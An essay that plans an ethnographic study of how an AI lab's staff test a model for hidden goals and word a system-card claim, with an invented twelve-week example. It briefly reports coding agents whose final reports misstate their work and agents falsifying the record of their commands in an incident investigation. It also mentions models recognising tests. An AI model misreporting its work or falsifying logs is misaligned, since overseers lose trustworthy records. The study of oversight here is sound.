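The observer should follow the claim from team to team, starting with the people who design and run the tests, then those who investigate odd results, those who write the card and those who approve it. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training data, an automated audit and analyses of the model's internal workings. The card also has a section on Claude's review of the assessment. An observer would keep a copy of the instructions staff gave Claude for that review and note whether anybody changed the text because of it.

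The most useful meeting to observe may be the one where staff plan the tests and decide what would count as a sign of a hidden goal. If they decide this only after reading the transcripts, they can define the sign to exclude whatever they found. The observer should also attend the regular discussions of results, the drafting sessions and the release decision. Access to the calendar of all meetings about the release would help the observer list the missed ones in the published study.

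The observer needs to keep every dated draft with its comments, including resolved comments, along with the test instructions, the logs of failed runs and the messages in which people settled what to do. The observer also needs a copy of each published version. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after releasing it, removing a quotation that came from a different model and updating the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research. The corrections were small, but a researcher who downloaded the card a week later would have had only a short list of changes as evidence of what the first version said.

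To track dropped results, the observer can list each test in a register as soon as somebody proposes it. The observer then records whether staff ran, repeated, reported or dropped the test, and the reason they gave at the time. Dropping a result is often right, since a broken tool can make an honest model look deceptive. But people tend to look for faults in results they don't like, as when Anthropic followed up only the five higher answers in its staff survey.

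A register of results would let the observer estimate how much it matters that staff recheck worrying results more often than reassuring ones. Suppose it lists 12 worrying results and 48 reassuring ones. Staff recheck nine of the worrying results and find six faulty, but recheck only six of the reassuring ones and find two faulty. If the other 42 were faulty at the same rate, the card would rely on 14 more faulty results. The number would be lower if staff had chosen the six reassuring results because they already looked doubtful. After the release, the team could recheck a random sample of the 42 to find out.

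### Trace ethnography

For much of this work, an observer may have nobody to watch. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, one AI model questions the model under test in simulated situations and another scores its behaviour. Anthropic runs 2,300 of these sessions for each model, using about 1,150 scenarios written by people. Reading them all at ten minutes per session would take 383 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. It would be more practical to read every session that staff argued about, plus 100 chosen at random.

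In *Trace Ethnography*, Geiger and Ribes (2011) describe a method for studying groups whose members work mainly through computers. The researcher first takes part in the group's work, then uses its logs and other records to reconstruct what people did. Geiger and Ribes developed the method on Wikipedia, where most editors never meet.

In a later essay, *Trace Ethnography*, Geiger (2016) describes a Wikipedia editor who wants an article removed quickly. The editor adds a short code to the page to alert administrators, any of whom can then delete the article without further discussion. The article's creator is not supposed to remove the code but can add another asking the administrators to wait. Geiger could follow such a dispute from the codes because he had edited Wikipedia himself, but his supervisor, David Ribes, could make little sense of the same records.

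*The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Geiger, 2009), the first study to use the method, examined how editors and automated programs worked together to ban a vandal. Much of the work lay in what people and programs passed to one another, so a researcher watching only the people would have missed it. The same is probably true at a company where AI agents write code, run tests and summarise the results.

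Geiger calls this ethnography only if the group's members themselves rely on the records. Code reviews and message threads at a frontier lab would probably qualify. A file listing an agent's every command might not, if nobody at the company opens it. The file could still be good evidence of what the agent did, but it would reveal little about how staff came to believe the result.

A coding agent typically leaves a plan, a log of its actions and a final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records across 5,851 sessions with real developers. The final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Some omissions are reasonable, since no developer wants a list of every file the agent opened, but a safety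 tester who reads only the report might not learn that the agent skipped some test scenarios. The observer should therefore keep all three records and note which ones the staff read.

The log itself can be incomplete or falsified. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group. The investigators estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, they found agents using techniques to falsify the record of their commands. An observer would need to check important entries against records the agent could not edit, such as the network's.

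An ethnographer also has far too much to read. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 coding sessions, which produced 102,233 raw records but only 2,336 episodes of interaction between a person and an agent, or about 52 per session. Those episodes are a sensible place to start because they show people giving instructions and reacting to the results.

An observer who relies on an AI model to do the reading might overrate the company's testing. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims that agents had made about their work, an AI model judged that the logs supported 66 of them. A human reader of the same logs accepted only 36.

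### An invented twelve-week study

The company, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The observer has already spent months learning the subject, and the company expects to release its model in week 11.

| Weeks | Where the observer works | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | With the people designing the tests | The test plan, the agreed signs of a hidden goal and the first register entries |
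| 3–5 | With the people running the tests | Instructions, failed runs, agents' plans, logs and reports, and a sample of transcripts |
| 6–7 | With the people investigating odd results | Each rival explanation, and why staff accepted or dropped it |
| 8–9 | With the authors of the system card | Every draft and comment |
| 10 | In the internal review and the release meeting | The version the executives received, and their questions |
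| 11 | With the authors again, during publication | The published card and any corrections |
| 12 | In interviews | Each person's account of particular moments in the notes |

By week 7 the testers have raised three objections: a hundred of the 2,000 audit sessions crashed, nobody can explain three suspicious-looking transcripts, and the model may have recognised some of the tests. The observer then codes each draft of the sentence.

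| Draft | Sentence | Qualifiers lost or gained | Evidence cited | Objections answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We saw no clear sign of hidden goals in the 1,900 sessions that finished. Three remain unexplained." | | Audit | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | "We saw no clear sign of hidden goals in 2,000 sessions. Two remain unexplained." | Lost "that finished" | Audit, with the crashed sessions rerun | 1 of 3 |
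| 3 | "We saw no sign of hidden goals in 2,000 sessions." | Lost "clear" and "Two remain unexplained" | The same | 1 of 3 |
| Published | "The model showed no sign of hidden goals, though it may have recognised some tests." | Lost "We saw" and "in 2,000 sessions", gained "may have recognised some tests" | Audit, and monitoring of staff use | 1 of 3, and another acknowledged |

The second draft is firmer than the first because the testers had rerun the crashed sessions and traced one strange transcript to a faulty tool. The third draft is firmer still, although nobody had learned anything new, and it omits the two unexplained transcripts. Evidence from monitoring was added later, but it does not explain those transcripts.

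The table can't show why the authors cut them. An author may have been shortening the summary and meant to describe the transcripts in an appendix, or a manager may have asked for a sentence that would fit the launch announcement. The observer's notes from week 9 might settle this. If they don't, the week 12 interviews can cover that deletion. A second researcher should also code the drafts without knowing their order, because someone who expects the wording to get firmer may see that change even if it isn't there.

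### What would count as careful reasoning

Before the twelve weeks begin, the plan should list the patterns that would count as good reasoning. If the observer chose them afterward, almost any story would fit the notes.

Careful staff would write down what counts as a sign of a hidden goal before seeing the results. If they later changed the definition, they would apply the new one to every session. They would look for faults in reassuring results as well as worrying ones, and remove a qualifier only when somebody had answered the objection behind it. The people approving the card could also name a result that would have made them publish a different sentence.

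Pressure to reassure may have shaped the claim if staff narrowed the definition after finding a transcript that met it, stopped testing at the first good result, or closed an objection because the release date was near. Pressure could also favor alarm, since researchers who expect dangerous AI might read a garbled transcript as evidence of a plot. The same rules should therefore apply to an alarming sentence.

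Some events should count for neither side. An executive who overrules a tester may have the better argument, and silence in a meeting may mean agreement or resignation. The invented team would get a mixed result, since it reran the crashed sessions but dropped the unexplained transcripts. Even a perfect score would not show that the model had no hidden goals, because careful people can run tests too weak to find them. As Havstad warned about laboratories, one release at one company would not show how other companies work.

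### Terms of entry

The closest precedent comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with outside academics to study its platforms' effects on the American election. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he sat through 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read e-mails and drafts. He spent more than 500 hours observing the project.

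Wagner observed Meta's employees and outside academics studying the platforms together, which is different from watching a company judge its own product. He still saw how a company can influence research without controlling the findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent. Wagner thought their studies were trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

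Meta refused one academic team's request for data on who followed whom. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that a different kind of network data had been available. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Because it is hard to request a record without knowing it exists, an ethnographer should ask at the start for a list of the relevant meetings, channels and documents.

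**Funding.** Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. An ethnographer could go further and have a foundation or university pay for everything. Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* describes an earlier arrangement in which nonprofit foundations funded the research and Facebook paid only its own costs.

**Publication.** Under that arrangement, Facebook could reject a publication only if the publication broke the law or endangered users' privacy. If the company withheld relevant data, the academics who ran the scheme had to say so publicly. Both terms would suit a study at a frontier lab. The company could correct facts and remove specified kinds of secrets, and a named outsider would settle disputes. The ethnographer would also need the right to report people's statements as their opinions, without the company vouching for their truth.

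A company might reasonably want time to repair a weakness in its monitoring before anyone describes it. The agreement should limit this delay, for example to six months after the release, because an open-ended delay works like a veto.

Each employee should be able to refuse to take part, or withdraw a remark, without the manager finding out, because a manager can't consent on behalf of the staff. Employees also need the company's written permission to discuss confidential work, which Anthropic has given employees for a METR investigation. To keep a speaker anonymous in a small team, the ethnographer may have to describe them only as "someone involved in testing" and accept a vaguer account.

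The ethnographer can't promise complete secrecy, because a court may demand the notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements with assessors should cover how to handle such demands and preserve whistleblowing rights. The ethnographer should explain these limits to staff before the first interview. The agreement also needs to specify whom the ethnographer will tell if they discover a serious danger, starting with a senior safety employee and then the board. Reporting the danger would change the events under study, but staying silent to protect the research would be much worse.

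**Secret and hazardous material.** A company will want notes about its technology kept on its own computers, while the people quoted in them will want the notes kept where the company can't read them. The observer could keep two sets, with technical details on a company laptop and remarks about people on the observer's own device, linked only by code numbers. METR already uses six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames and rehearses awkward questions with new staff. It also warns them not to say that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out what they do have. For a study of hidden goals, the published account should leave out anything that explains how to evade a monitor.

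### Can the observer follow the argument?

Lynch's complaint about Latour would apply to any observer who couldn't follow the staff's technical arguments. But the observer doesn't have to be an AI researcher. Harry Collins, who followed the dispute over Weber's gravitational wave detectors, and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a field competently and make reasonable technical judgements without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking with specialists for a long time. Contributory expertise also includes the ability to do the work.

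To test himself, Collins answered seven technical questions that a gravitational wave physicist also answered, and nine other physicists tried to work out which answers were his. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a harder version with eight new questions and additional participants. Specialists marked the answers out of 32.

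| Who answered | Average mark from specialists |
|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 |
| Collins | 25 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 |

The test involved only a few people, and Collins had an advantage because he had spent years around the people who set and marked the questions. The test also rewarded good explanations, which are easier to practise than spotting a flaw in an experiment. Still, he did much better than trained scientists from neighbouring fields, so a general scientific education cannot replace time spent with the specialists.

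In the same test, Collins, who had been visiting the field less often, marked the physicists down on one question because he had missed a change in their thinking over the previous decade. Alignment research changes faster than that, so an ethnographer's knowledge could be out of date within months. The company's testers could ask the observer similar questions before week 1. If the observer did badly, the study should wait, or a technically trained partner should join it.

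When physicists detected a possible gravitational wave in September 2015, Collins saved 104 of their e-mails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He could read the words, but often couldn't tell how seriously to take an argument because he didn't know who was making it. A researcher doing trace ethnography with a company's full message archive would have the same trouble without having met the staff.

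### Being watched, being won over and being late

People may behave differently when observed. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that assessors can't see. Staff would find it hard to keep up a performance for twelve weeks with a deadline approaching, but they could still hold one important conversation elsewhere. They might also reason more carefully than usual, which would make the company look better in the study than it normally is.

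The observer could partly check whether their presence changed the team's behavior by coding drafts of the company's previous system card, which staff wrote before they expected anyone to study them. If staff dropped six qualifiers without answering the objections last time and only one this time, the observer's presence may be the reason. The team might also have improved for other reasons, so it would be useful to code drafts written after the observer left, too.

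The observer may also come to share the staff's outlook, as Gusterson did at Livermore. Collins writes that he came to like the physicists "and like their project". Charnock and colleagues suggest moving assessors between companies, making them wait before taking a job at one they have assessed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Regular moves would not suit an ethnographer, who would lose months of learning each time. Instead, a colleague who has never met the staff could read the notes every two weeks and argue for the interpretation the observer likes least. The patterns written down in advance would also make it harder for the observer to excuse a friend.

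The timing is more difficult. Anthropic published a system card on 9 June 2026, and others followed on 30 June, 24 July and 1 September. A twelve-week study of the first card, on the schedule above, would have ended in mid-June. If writing it up took another twelve weeks, the fourth card would have appeared before anyone could read the results. Wagner began observing the Meta project in June 2020, and its first four papers came out three years later. The public can't use a study like this to decide whether to trust the model it follows, which is a question for an auditor.

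A late study can still be useful if the company's habits last longer than its models. The way staff plan tests, treat strange results and edit drafts may stay the same over several releases, although a reorganisation could change it suddenly. The rapid pace also helps, because an ethnographer who stayed for six months might see the same decision made several times. The ethnographer could publish a short account of the method and the access after three months, and the full analysis later. Telling staff about a fault during the study would help them sooner, but from then on the ethnographer would be studying a team that had taken the ethnographer's advice.
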